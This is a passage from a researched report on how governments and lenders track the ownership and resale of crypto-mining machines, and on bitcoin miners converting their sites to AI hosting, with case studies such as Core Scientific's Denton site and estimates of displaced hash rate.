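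The study is therefore much better evidence about where new machines went than about where China's old ones did. Any used machines declared under the same codes would be mixed in with new ones. Komaromi and colleagues argue that leaving out second-hand trade matters only if used machines went to different countries from new ones. Older machines went to places with very cheap power, such as Venezuela, which suggests that the destinations did differ.

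The study cannot follow a machine beyond the first country it reached, apart from the correction for Hong Kong. Komaromi and colleagues tested whether trade within customs unions changed their results, but only for the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur. Kyrgyzstan is in a customs union with Kazakhstan and Russia, so some of its imports may have ended up in either country. If BitFuFu sent a machine from China to Kazakhstan in 2021 and on to North America in 2022, it would appear in the data only as a Kazakh import.

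## Has anyone kept a working register of mining machines?

Russia has come closest to keeping a working register. Its tax service requires companies that host mining machines to report each quarter the serial number of every machine that ran on their premises. But hosts don't have to report sales, and many miners have stayed out of the system.

Other governments have mostly listed operators or sites. Such lists can help manage an electricity grid, which is usually why governments wanted them. They are of little use for tracking resale, because a company could sell every machine it owns without changing its entry in a register of operators.

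### Russia's record of serial numbers

Russia legalised mining in November 2024 and set up two registers, one for miners and one for "mining infrastructure operators", companies that provide space and power for other people's machines. In its guide for these operators, *Как включиться в реестр операторов майнинговой инфраструктуры*, the tax service asks for details of their senior staff and sites.

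The machines themselves appear in a separate quarterly return, which the Federal Tax Service's *Формат представления в налоговый орган сведений, указанных в пункте 1 статьи 86.5* (2025) sets out field by field. For each machine, the host has to give:

- its serial number
- its model, either as a code from an official list or as a description with its hash rate and power use
- the number of hours it ran that quarter
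- the address of the site
- the identity of the client who was mining with it.

The return also covers the client's electricity use, the coins mined and the mining pool. The tax service's instructions for hosts, *Методика формирования файла со сведениями по ст. 86.5 НК РФ*, call for a separate record for every machine. Miners file their own monthly report, and *Методика формирования файла отчета майнера* also calls for one record per machine.

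The tax service could use these returns to trace some resales, even though the returns have no field for them. Suppose a serial number appears under one client in Irkutsk in the first quarter and under another in Khakassia, a region in southern Siberia, in the second. The machine has moved and has probably changed owners, though the second client might only be renting it. Someone would have to compare the returns to notice, possibly several months after the move.

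A machine that leaves the system is much harder to follow. The form accepts between 1 and 2,208 hours, the total in a 92-day quarter, so a host cannot enter a machine that stood idle throughout. Hosts can also leave out any site where nobody mined that quarter. A machine in storage therefore disappears from the returns, just like one that its owner has exported, scrapped or sold to an unregistered miner. A return like Russia's would have omitted the machines that Bit Digital had waiting for hosting space in March 2022.

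The format also relies on hosts to report serial numbers honestly. It accepts any text of up to 255 characters and doesn't require proof that the manufacturer issued the number.

### Who is missing from Russia's registers?

On 1 October 2026 the register of miners had 1,473 entries, 654 for companies and 819 for sole traders. CNews's *Майнинг охладился* (2026), based on an analysis by the consultancy Quattor Advisory, reports that 365 miners joined in the first nine months of the year and 375 left. It was the first time the register had shrunk. About 65% of the departing miners left by choice, and Quattor's managing partner said that some business owners were selling their equipment.

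A register of machines ought to catch those sales. If the buyer uses a registered host, the machines should turn up in a later return. But private individuals don't have to join the register if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month and mining is legal where they live. The rating agency ACRA calculates in *Майнинг: всем выйти из сумрака?* (2026) that two Antminer S21 Pros, a recent model, use 5,263 kilowatt-hours a month. Six of the old S9s would also fit under the limit. A farm could legally sell a thousand S21 Pros to 500 households without any of the buyers having to register as a miner.

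Estimates of illegal mining vary widely. Acsour's *Illegal Mining in Russia* (2026) reports that Anatoly Aksakov, head of the financial markets committee in the State Duma, Russia's lower house, put the number of illegal miners at more than 190,000, against about 5,500 legal ones. That would make fewer than 3% of miners legal. An article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites an earlier estimate that up to two thirds of active mining businesses were unregistered, which would leave at least a third on the register.

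These figures probably count different things. If the 1,473 registered miners were a third of all mining businesses, there would be about 4,400 businesses, far fewer than 190,000. MEXC's article also reports nearly 197,000 identified mining facilities, many of them unregistered. Aksakov's figure may well be a similar count, in which a few machines in a garage would count the same as a large farm. His 5,500 legal miners presumably include people who didn't have to join the register.

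Neither estimate gives the number of missing machines. If 190,000 illegal miners had two machines each, they would have 380,000 in total, less than twice as many as BitRiver alone was reported to have in 2021. If they had ten each, they would have 1.9 million. So Russia could have serial numbers for most of its mining machines or for only a small minority.

The size of the register also doesn't reliably show whether mining is growing. The number of registered miners fell slightly in the first three quarters of 2026, while the combined capacity of Russia's data centres and mining equipment rose by about 24%, according to the news agency Prime's *Мощность ЦОДов и устройств для майнеров в России выросла на 24%* (2026). Ordinary data centres may account for much of that rise, but the number of mining farms also grew, by 8% between late July and September, according to Sergeeva's *Число майнинговых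 ферм в России выросло на 8%* (2026). Large companies may have been replacing sole traders, since the register gained 40 companies and lost 50 sole traders over the nine months.

### Why miners stay out, and what Russia does about it

Registering often doesn't pay, because households buy electricity at subsidised prices while registered businesses pay commercial rates and tax. ACRA compared the two for small farms that exceed the household limit. In Moscow, a farm with three S21 Pros would lose 135,000 roubles a year on household rates and earn 6,000 roubles (about $78) as a registered company. In Khakassia, where power is very cheap, a ten-machine farm would earn about 233,000 roubles unregistered and at least 585,000 if it registered and had a medium-voltage connection. ACRA found few other regions where a small farm had a good financial reason to register.

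The government has therefore looked for unregistered miners through their electricity use. In July 2025 it launched another register, of mining equipment, and sent it to regions with a lot of mining. The Block's *Russia rolls out crypto mining equipment registry amid crackdown on illegal miners* describes its main purpose as identifying how much power miners use. CoinGeek's *Russia launches registry for BTC mining equipment* points out that when the Energy Ministry proposed the register that February, it was unclear whether owners would have to register machines when they bought them or only once they were running. The difference is crucial for resale because registration at purchase would create a record each time a machine changed hands, while registration at start-up would miss machines that went into storage or abroad.

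Information about unusually high household electricity use also goes to the tax service and prosecutors, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*'s *В Центробанке призвали не заниматься домашним майнингом криптовалют* (2026). It can lead officials to a hidden mining farm, though a meter reading doesn't identify the machines or where their owner got them.

Since 30 May 2026, hosts, and miners who run their own sites, have also had to register the external internet addresses that their machines use. They have five working days to report a change. The tax service can remove them from the register for missing or wrong information, and they cannot return for a year, according to Acsour's *New Requirements for Miners from May 30, 2026* (2026). The addresses could help officials match a registered site to traffic they see elsewhere, but thousands of machines can share one external address, so addresses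 cannot replace serial numbers.

Parliament has moved towards harsher penalties. A bill that passed its first reading in May 2026 would fine companies up to 2 million roubles for mining in regions where it is banned and let the authorities confiscate their equipment. It would also penalise data centres that serve unregistered miners, as Acsour's *Draft Law on Fines for Illegal Mining Passes First Reading* (2026) reports. KKMP's *The State Duma passed a bill criminalizing illegal cryptocurrency mining* (2026) describes a second bill, which passed its first reading on 27 May and would make unregistered mining a crime. Penalties for data centres could be particularly effective, because a large farm needs a building and a power connection, which makes it much harder to hide than a few machines at home.

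### Licences in Kazakhstan, Iran and Venezuela

Kazakhstan at first asked miners only to notify the government, which was not enough once thousands of machines arrived from China and the country ran short of power. In March 2022, its financial monitoring agency announced that 106 mines had shut down after inspections, some voluntarily and some because they were operating illegally.

A law that took effect in April 2023 replaced notification with two kinds of licence, one for companies with their own mining sites and one for owners who put their machines in somebody else's licensed site. This sensibly separates the owner of the machines from the owner of the building, who could easily be confused in a register of sites. The authorities also collect information about the hardware. A sale between two licensed miners should therefore be traceable in principle, but a sale to a buyer abroad takes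 the machine outside the licensing system.

Iran had less success. It recognised mining as an industry in 2019 and required miners to get a licence from the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade. In July 2020 the government gave them a month to declare who they were, how large their farms were and what equipment they used. Less than a year later, President Hassan Rouhani said that 85% of mining in the country was unlicensed.

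Licensed miners in Iran paid far more for electricity than people on subsidised rates did, and a licence did not guarantee that they could keep operating. During blackouts in May 2021, Rouhani banned all mining for almost four months, including by licence holders. Miners who had declared their farms were the easiest to switch off. Iran's share of bitcoin mining on the Cambridge map later fell to almost nothing, but some miners may just have become better at hiding.

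Venezuela's 2020 rules covered more of the trade. They required licences to import, sell or use mining equipment, so resellers would have needed one. But the agency in charge was caught up in a corruption scandal in 2023, and in 2024 the government moved to disconnect all mining farms from the grid. The rules were never in force under a functioning agency for long enough to show whether dealers would comply.

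### The United States: a survey that lasted a month

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, ordered commercial miners to answer a monthly survey about their sites, electricity use and equipment. It planned to run the survey for six months. The agency already had a list of 137 mining sites, compiled from public information, and estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity, a range the survey was meant to narrow. The survey would also have provided the first official national data on mining equipment, though for whole sites rather than individual machines.

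US agencies must normally invite public comment before imposing a new survey. The EIA obtained emergency approval to skip that step, arguing that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could strain the grid. Riot Platforms, a listed mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued on 22 February. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing there was no emergency.

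The EIA settled a week later. It agreed to drop the emergency survey, destroy the answers it had already received and use the normal process for any new survey. No court ruled that the government could not ask miners these questions. The agency lost its data because it had skipped the normal process, which would have taken only months.

Texas has a narrower scheme. Under a rule adopted in November 2024, mining sites that can draw more than 75 megawatts from the state's main grid must register with the Public Utility Commission. They report their location, ownership and expected electricity demand, and update the information every year. A site that fails to register can be fined up to $25,000 a day.

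A 75-megawatt site can run about 23,000 Antminer S19s. The owner could replace all of them with newer machines, sell the old ones abroad and file almost the same registration the following year. That hardly matters for grid planning, because the commission needs to know how much the site's power demand might suddenly rise or fall, and the rule provides that information.

### The mine beside the missile base

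On 13 May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its bitcoin mining site in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and remove its equipment. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. The order described a risk that specialised, foreign-made equipment on the site could be used for spying.

MineOne had bought the land in June 2022, almost two years earlier. Nobody notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases. The committee began investigating after a tip from the public. According to *The New York Times*, Microsoft, which has a data centre nearby, had raised concerns about the site in 2022.

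The mine had visible buildings, a large power supply and an owner named in the land records. But that owner was an investment partnership, and the records did not show who was behind it. A register of sites or machines would have had the same weakness if it had asked only for the legal owner.

Texas's rule might also have missed the case. Days before the order, the American mining company CleanSpark had agreed to buy two MineOne sites in Cheyenne with a combined capacity of 75 megawatts, so neither site alone exceeded the Texas threshold.

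### When miners describe their business as something else

The Swedish Tax Agency reviewed 21 companies that had mined cryptocurrency in data centres between 2020 and 2023. It concluded that 18 of them had given misleading or incomplete descriptions of their business, and demanded about 990 million kronor (roughly $90 million) in tax and penalties. Several companies appealed.

The dispute was over value added tax (VAT). A Swedish company that sells computing services can usually reclaim the VAT it pays on equipment. In the agency's view, a company that mines for itself cannot, because it has no identifiable customer. With Swedish VAT at 25%, a company could reclaim $3,000 on a $12,000 machine, which gave companies a strong reason to tell the agency that they were renting out computing power.

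The case shows the risk of designing a register that relies on what owners say they do. Inspecting the hardware would only partly solve this problem. It wouldn't show whether the owner of an ASIC miner was mining for itself or selling the hash rate to a customer. With graphics cards, an inspector couldn't even be sure that they were mining without seeing what software they ran.

### Recognising machines from the blocks they find

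Some information about mining hardware doesn't depend on honest reporting. Every bitcoin block includes the winning nonce, the arbitrary number that a miner changes between guesses. A nonce can take about 4.3 billion values, all equally likely to win, so the winning nonces would be spread evenly if all machines tried every value equally often.

Designers of mining chips divide the range of nonces among many small processing units, and some designs skip certain values or try them less often. A plot of winning nonces therefore has visible stripes and gaps, which change as new machines replace old ones. In *The Signal & the Nonce* (2023), the data company Coin Metrics matched these patterns to particular models of mining machine.

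Coin Metrics first needed samples of nonces from known machines to establish each model's pattern. It then looked for the mixture of models that best explained the nonces in recent blocks. A simplified case with one unusual model shows how this works. Suppose the model never uses a region that makes up a share g of the possible values, while all other machines use the whole range evenly. If a share s of winning nonces falls in that region, the model's share of the hash rate is

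w = 1 − s / g.

If the region covers 20% of the range but contains only 12% of winning nonces, the model has 40% of the hash rate. A month has about 4,320 blocks, so the standard error would be around 2.5 percentage points. Rare models are harder to measure. A model with 1% of the hash rate wins only about 43 blocks a month, and luck alone could easily change that number by six or seven.

Coin Metrics found that Bitmain's Antminers did most of the mining. It also estimated that the average machine's electricity use per trillion guesses fell from about 89 joules in July 2018 to about 34 in May 2023, and from this it estimated the network's power use at 13.4 gigawatts. This improved on earlier estimates, which assumed that miners ran whichever machines seemed profitable.

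The method can give a rough count of machines. If S19s running at 95 TH/s made up 40% of an 800 EH/s network, there would be about 3.4 million of them. The estimate could be wrong if two models use the same chip or if modified software changes the order in which a machine tries nonces. It leaves out machines that are switched off.

But the pattern comes from the chip's design, so every S19 of the same type produces the same one, whoever owns it and wherever it runs. Many blocks also carry the name of the mining pool that found them, which could show that one pool's members use older machines than another's, but not who those members are. Coin Metrics can therefore tell that old S9s are disappearing from the network, but not whether their owners scrapped them or put them in storage.

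### Which designs produced usable data?

| Scheme | What it lists | Who reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's quarterly returns | Machines | Hosting companies | Serial numbers, but only for machines that ran at reporting sites |
| Russia's register of miners | Operators | Companies and sole traders | 1,473 entries in October 2026, with many miners missing |
| Kazakhstan's licences | Operators, with some hardware data | Site owners and machine owners | Separates the owner of the machines from the host |
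| Iran's licences | Operators | Miners | 85% of mining unlicensed in 2021, by the president's estimate |
| EIA survey | Sites | Commercial miners | Stopped within a month, and the data destroyed |
| Texas's registration | Sites above 75 megawatts | Site owners or operators | Useful for planning the grid, but not for tracing machines |

The most detailed data come from hosting companies, which handle the machines, bill each client for electricity and usually want to stay in business at the same address. They can copy serial numbers from their own stock lists with little effort, and officials can visit to check them. A machine's owner, by contrast, may be a foreign company that officials cannot easily reach. But a host that knows when a client takes a machine away may not know who gets it next.

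Electricity use can help find large mining sites, but it is a poor way to count machines. Texas's threshold works because few owners could hide a 75-megawatt connection. Russia's much lower limit still leaves out households with a handful of machines, which are natural buyers for a mining farm's old equipment.

Owners seem much more likely to cooperate when registration benefits them. Iran charged licensed miners more for power and then shut them down along with the unlicensed ones. In Khakassia, registration can more than double a small farm's profit, so miners there have a reason to register even if nobody is looking for them.

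## What changed hands when bitcoin miners turned to AI hosting?

Bitcoin miners that moved into AI kept their sites, grid connections and power contracts, and got rid of their mining machines. ASIC miners cannot run AI, so new AI chips had to replace them, and these chips often belonged to someone else. The deals mostly transferred access to electricity, and few used AI chips, if any, changed hands.

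AI companies wanted the miners' sites because connecting a large new data centre to the grid can take years. Analyst Brett Knoblauch told Fortune in 2025 that miners were the only place to find power at the right scale. Mining, meanwhile, paid badly, and in the second quarter of 2026 it cost Core Scientific, a large American mining company, $33.7 million to mine $21.5 million worth of bitcoin (Core Scientific, 2026).

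Some former miners lease out powered space, some buy AI chips and rent them out, and some sell the whole business to a buyer who wants the power. The choice matters for resale because it determines who will own the chips when they are old.

### Converting a site

The owner first has to remove the mining machines, and often much of the building around them. Ben Gagnon runs Keel Infrastructure, formerly the mining company Bitfarms. According to *Meet 'Captain Keel,' the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner* (Tully, 2026), he decided in late 2023 that the company should demolish its mines, sell the machines and supply the power to new plants on the same land.

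Core Scientific also demolished parts of its mining sites. It wrongly added the value of assets due for demolition to the cost of its new data centres instead of writing them down. In March 2026 it announced that it would restate its accounts for most periods from mid-2024 to September 2025. For more than a year, then, even a listed company's accounts were a misleading guide to what stood on its sites.

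AI hosting also usually needs more reliable power than mining. A mine that loses power for an hour loses an hour's income, and many miners switch off on purpose when electricity is expensive. AI customers usually expect power almost all the time, so the site needs batteries to cover the first moments of a power cut, generators for longer ones, and spare electrical equipment in case something breaks.

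Cooling has to change too. Most ASIC miners need only fans and outside air. An Antminer S19 draws about 3.25 kilowatts, whereas a cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's recent chips draws around 120 kilowatts, about as much as 37 S19s. Air cannot easily carry away that much heat from such a small space, so the newest systems use liquid cooling.

The network also needs replacing, because an AI site needs dense fibre between its chips and a fast external connection, whereas a mine can manage with an ordinary internet connection.

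Finally, the owner of the chips installs and tests them. Core Scientific told investors in March 2026 that a section of a site generally starts earning rent within 90 days of receiving power, according to MarketBeat. By then it had delivered power to about 350 megawatts of capacity, and its tenant was paying for close to 200 megawatts.

The best-documented conversion is Core Scientific's former mine in Denton, Texas. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) reconstructs its history from satellite images, company statements and state construction filings. Work began in November 2024, and the first 8 megawatts of AI capacity started running seven months later. The site had 67 megawatts by the end of 2025 and 262 megawatts by July 2026. The conversion took twenty months, and about three quarters of the capacity was added in the last six.

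Fitting out the interior of one more building at Denton would cost $110 million and take nine months from September 2026, according to a state filing. Epoch AI expects the building to add 20 megawatts, so the fit-out would cost about $5.5 million per megawatt. It also expects the site's total cost, including chips, to rise by about $800 million. The interior work would be only about a seventh of that increase, and most of the rest would presumably go to chips and other computing equipment.

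Fred Thiel, chief executive of the mining company MARA, doubted in 2025 that miners could make this change easily. The costs support his view. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* found that six companies that already had regular income from hosting AI or similar computing were spending nearly fifteen times that income on equipment and construction. Denton shows that a miner can make the change with a tenant that pays for much of the work, but a miner without such a tenant has to find the money before it has a customer.

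### The miner as landlord

Core Scientific's main tenant is CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that once mined Ethereum. The two companies announced their first deal in March 2024, for a site in Austin, Texas. That deal grew into contracts for about 590 megawatts at several sites. The contracts run for 12 years and bring in about $850 million a year, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. CoreWeave owns the chips, and Core Scientific supplies the building, power and cooling.

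If CoreWeave used all 590 megawatts around the clock, the rent would come to

$850 million / (590 MW × 8,760 hours) ≈ $164 per megawatt-hour.

That fits TheEnergyMag's estimate of roughly $140 to $200 for companies that act mainly as landlords. Bitmain's newest mining machine earns about $179 per megawatt-hour, so the rent isn't obviously better than mining with the best equipment. But a miner has to buy that machine and pay for its electricity, and its income changes every day, while a landlord has a long contract and can often pass the electricity bill on to the tenant.

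CoreWeave, the tenant, also paid for most of the work to convert the sites, though Core Scientific kept control of them. In the last quarter of 2025, CoreWeave funded $226.2 million, or 81%, of the $279.2 million that Core Scientific spent on construction and equipment.

CoreWeave tried to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for $9 billion in July 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October. The purchase would have put the chips and the sites under one owner without moving any chips.

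In July 2026 Core Scientific announced 15-year agreements with another tenant, the chip designer AMD, for about 530 megawatts across five sites. The leases alone don't show who will own the chips in those buildings, because AMD could keep them or sell them to a cloud company that takes over the space.

Under this arrangement, CoreWeave can sell its old chips, move them to another site or scrap them, and its landlord, Core Scientific, has no say. Core Scientific's staff would probably notice thousands of servers being trucked away but, like the hosting companies in Russia, might not know who bought them.

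### The miner as owner of the chips

IREN, an Australian company that mined bitcoin in Canada and Texas, chose to own the chips itself. In November 2025 it announced a five-year contract, worth about $9.7 billion, to supply Microsoft with computing, with Microsoft paying a fifth in advance. IREN agreed to buy the chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion and install them at its site in Childress, Texas, in new buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

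The contract comes to about $1,100 per megawatt-hour if that capacity runs continuously, nearly seven times what Core Scientific charges CoreWeave. The difference mostly pays for the chips and for running them. IREN's equipment alone costs about 60% of the contract's value, before buildings, staff and electricity.

Owning the chips is also riskier. TheEnergyMag points out that a company selling computing loses money when its chips sit idle or become obsolete, while a landlord still collects rent. Of the companies TheEnergyMag compared, Bitdeer, another mining company, had the highest AI cloud revenue per megawatt-hour, at about $1,213, but its AI cloud business cost more to run than it earned.

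Microsoft uses the chips for five years without owning them. Unless the companies agree otherwise, IREN will still have them when the contract ends in the early 2030s. IREN can then find another customer, rent them out at a lower price or sell them. A former mining company that has sold old ASIC miners may well have the contacts and experience to sell old AI chips too.

### Selling the company with its sites

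SWI Group, an investment company listed in Amsterdam, took control of the private bitcoin miner Genesis Digital Assets in the summer of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Max-Hervé George Found the Gold in FTX's Bitcoin Miner* (2026). The trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had paid $1.15 billion for a stake in Genesis. SWI's chief executive, Max-Hervé George, said he had "zero interest" in bitcoin mining and wanted Genesis's sites, most of which are in the United States, for AI.

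SWI bought its first stake in June for $500 million. RTTNews' *SWI Group Announces Acquisition Of Significant Shareholding In Genesis Digital Assets* reports that the stake included 38.3% of all the shares, but 77.2% of the $1.124 billion that preferred shareholders were entitled to receive ahead of other shareholders if the company was sold or closed. By mid-August SWI had raised its stake to more than 70%, according to Pulse 2.0's *SWI Group Puts More Than 80% Of Its Capital Into 4+ GW*.

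Genesis kept its land, machines and power contracts when its shares were sold, so land records and equipment lists did not need to change. A register of operators that listed only Genesis, without its shareholders, would not have changed either.

Some details of the sale are public because the buyer is a listed company and had to inform its investors, but they were released in stages. An earlier release from SWI Group referred to "digital infrastructure and technology-enabled businesses" and described the regulatory proceedings as confidential. It gave the same figures, 38.3% and 77.2%, that later appeared in the announcement about Genesis.

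Even the number of sites is uncertain. RTTNews reports 15 facilities with 1.3 gigawatts of grid connections, while International Business Times reports 18 facilities with 1.2 gigawatts. The two outlets may count small or unused sites differently. In November 2026 the sites were drawing 645 megawatts, about half their secured capacity.

Buying a site also doesn't settle who will own the AI chips there. SWI raised about $900 million in October to convert the sites, and could lease them out as Core Scientific does. But in SWI Group's *SWI becomes an NVIDIA Cloud Partner (NCP)*, George describes land, power and buildings as the first step, with chips and AI services to follow.

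### Who owns what at Denton?

At a single converted site, four different companies can have an interest in the same hardware. The table shows them for Denton.

| Role | Who | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Core Scientific | Company results and state construction filings |
| Owner of the chips | CoreWeave | The companies' announced contract |
| Lender against the chips | Uncertain | CoreWeave discloses large loans, but they are hard to match to one site |
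| User of the chips | Probably OpenAI | A press report of CoreWeave's plans |

The landlord is the easiest to identify, because converting a building requires permits and contractors. CoreWeave's ownership of the chips is also well established, because both companies have told investors about the deal. We know much less about who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the likely user, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that CoreWeave planned to rent the site's computing power to OpenAI.

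No public count of the chips exists. Epoch AI estimates that the site has as much computing capacity as 253,000 H100s, and believes the chips are Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the site would have roughly 110,000 of them. Like the counts of Ethereum's graphics cards, this estimate depends on assumptions, in this case about the type of chip and the amount of power.

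For a large new data centre, the estimate is probably good enough for a government to conclude that somebody there could train an advanced model. It is much less useful for detecting resale, because if CoreWeave sold 5,000 of the chips and replaced them with newer ones, the building would look the same from above and might use about the same amount of electricity.

Some sites involve even longer chains of companies. According to a headline in TheEnergyMag, a 2026 deal linked the AI developer Anthropic, the cloud company Lambda, Nvidia and a Texas data centre belonging to Hut 8, the former Ethereum miner. An inspector at a site like that might find that different companies own, control and use the chips.

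### What lenders know about the chips

AI chips are so expensive that many owners borrow to buy them, with the chips as collateral. These loans leave a record, which mining on graphics cards mostly did not. CoreWeave's prospectus describes two such loans, for up to $2.3 billion in 2023 and up to $7.6 billion in 2024.

They work roughly as follows:

1. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and the contract with the customer who will use them.
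2. The lenders release money in stages as the subsidiary buys equipment.
3. The customer's payments go towards repaying the loan.
4. If the subsidiary stops paying, the lenders can take the chips.

The lenders therefore have a financial reason to check that the chips exist and know where they are. They can ask for equipment lists and inspections, and a borrower normally needs their permission to sell a large part of the collateral. While the loan lasts, a lender's private files could come close to a chain-of-custody record.

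In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI does use Denton, this loan may have paid for some of the chips there. But the loan could cover equipment at several sites, so an outsider cannot tell from it what equipment is in any one building.

The public part of the record is even less detailed. An American lender usually files a notice with the borrower's home state to protect its claim against other creditors. The notice names the borrower and describes the collateral, but the description can be as broad as "all assets" and need not include serial numbers. The notice normally expires after five years unless the lender renews it.

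Once the owner has repaid the loan, the lender has no reason to track the chips and no power to stop a sale. The owner may well start thinking about replacing them around the same time, which would make resale harder to trace.

Many chips are also not collateral for any loan. A rich company can buy them with its own cash, and a landlord's lender may have a claim on the building but not on the tenant's servers. Core Scientific raised about $4.3 billion from new debt in the first half of 2026 and repaid $1 billion of older debt. These figures don't show which of its buildings, if any, the new lenders could claim. Core Scientific cannot simply pledge CoreWeave's chips, because it does not own them. IREN owns its chips and can borrow against them directly. TheEnergyMag reported that it borrowed $2.8 billion this way in 2026.

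### How far had the shift gone by late 2026?

A few companies had nearly completed the switch from bitcoin mining to AI hosting, while others had barely begun. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* gives revenue for the second quarter of 2026, in millions of dollars. Its AI figures include revenue from some other demanding computing work.

| Company | AI and similar revenue | Mining revenue | AI share of the two |
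|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | 136.7 | 27.5 | 83% |
| TeraWulf | 31.9 | 12.8 | 71% |
| Riot Platforms | 23.2 | 113.7 | 17% |
| Bitdeer | 14.0 | 197.1 | 7% |

AI's share of Core Scientific's revenue is slightly inflated because it includes $35.1 million of electricity that the company resold to tenants at cost. Without that, the share was 79%, still a very quick rise from 39% two quarters earlier. By the third quarter, hosting revenue had risen again to $215.4 million, and tenants were paying for 485 megawatts, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

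The four companies together got 37% of this revenue from AI. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported in April that the industry was on track to get most of its revenue from AI by the end of the year. That forecast could still be right, because the 37% leaves out IREN, whose AI cloud was by then bringing in about $1 billion a year, and new sites were opening quickly. Mining revenue was also shrinking, which raises AI's share even if a company gains no AI customers.

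Core Scientific plans to stop mining by 31 December 2026, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026). The same article reports that CleanSpark has signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, and names American Bitcoin and BitFuFu among the few listed companies still concentrating on mining. Core Scientific doesn't expect to devote all its power to AI until 2028, so some of its capacity may be used for neither mining nor AI for a while.

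Keel shut down all its American mines in the second quarter of 2026 to make room for data centres, which it planned to rent to AI companies. It had given up much of its old income and had no AI revenue yet, though it was still mining in Canada. Counting Keel as a converted miner would exaggerate how much AI computing power the industry has added.

Other sites do both mining and AI work. In 2025 Hyperscale Data was running bitcoin machines and Nvidia chips at the same data centre in Michigan, which had about 30 megawatts of power and plans for 340. Labelling that site only "mining" or only "AI" would have left out part of what it did. MARA, whose chief executive had doubted that conversion would be easy, was still adding mining machines in mid-2026 and had only a small AI business.

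These cases give a reasonable idea of how fast power and space can change hands. SWI went from buying its first stake in Genesis to holding a clear majority in about two months, though it had been preparing the purchase since at least February. Denton took twenty months from the start of construction to full operation. A government watching for new AI data centres would therefore have had over a year's notice at Denton from construction permits alone, but could have missed the change of control at Genesis by watching only buildings.

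These sites provide far less evidence about the resale of AI chips, because nearly all their chips are still with their first owners. Most of the chips at Denton were installed in 2026. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its computing equipment over six years, which would run to about 2032 for those chips, well before its 12-year lease from Core Scientific ends. It will probably replace them at least once during the lease, and sooner than 2032 if newer chips do much more work with the same electricity.

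## What happened to the bitcoin machines that AI displaced?

Outsiders can trace very few of the displaced bitcoin machines to a new owner. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, publicly listed mining companies lost computing power equal to roughly 250,000 to 490,000 machines. Their accounts show that many machines had lost value, stood idle or were up for sale, but the clearest sale to a named buyer involved only 6,840 machines.

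A fall of more than half in mining revenue per unit of computing power between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of November 2026 also contributed to the decline. Owners would have switched off many of their older machines even if no AI company had wanted the space.

### How much computing power disappeared

TheEnergyMag estimates each company's hash rate from the bitcoin it produces. A company that earns 5% of the new coins must be supplying about 5% of the network's hash rate. The table shows the series from August 2026, in EH/s. The middle row is the network's hash rate minus that of the listed miners.

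| | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed miners | 368.3 | 344.4 | 319.0 | −13.4% |
| All other miners | 702.7 | 648.6 | 638.0 | −9.2% |
| Whole network | 1,071 | 993 | 957 | −10.6% |

Besides idle machines, a company's estimate leaves out any whose hash rate it has leased to someone else.

TheEnergyMag has also published other figures. *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift*, from May, shows listed miners falling only from 297 to 291 EH/s in the first quarter, but it covers ten companies and leaves out Cango, which shrank more than any other. Its figures for the whole network are also lower than those in the August series, by 86 EH/s for the last quarter of 2025 and 120 EH/s for the next. Both gaps are bigger than the listed miners' whole loss. A third article, from September, puts that loss at 56 EH/s, or 15%. The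 August series is the most useful here because it includes Cango and gives both quarters.

Listed miners lost 49.3 EH/s (49.3 million TH/s) in the August series. That is about 250,000 machines at 200 TH/s each, or 490,000 at 100 TH/s. The newest machines are much faster than either speed, but companies usually retire their old ones first.

These are net figures, so they understate how many machines the companies removed. Bitdeer, which makes its own machines, added about 19 EH/s over the same period. The other listed miners together lost 68.7 EH/s, equivalent to 340,000 to 690,000 machines, and even that total is net of growth at some of them.

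### Weak income or AI?

Hash price is what a given amount of computing power earns in a day. Miners usually quote it per petahash per second (PH/s), or 1,000 TH/s. It averaged about $55 in the third quarter of 2025 and had fallen to $35 by November, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining's Toughest Margin Crunch* (2025). VanEck's *Mid-July 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) puts it at $30.60 in July 2026, and CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) puts it at $25.70 on 30 November.

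The electricity price at which a machine breaks even is

p = X / (24 × e)

where X is the hash price in dollars and e is the energy the machine needs for a trillion guesses, in joules (J/TH). The table compares an Antminer S19, at about 34 J/TH, with a recent machine at 14 J/TH.

| Date | Hash price | S19 breaks even at | Recent machine breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $55 | 6.7 cents per kWh | 16.4 cents |
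| November 2025 | $35 | 4.3 cents | 10.4 cents |
| July 2026 | $30.60 | 3.7 cents | 9.1 cents |
| 30 November 2026 | $25.70 | 3.1 cents | 7.6 cents |

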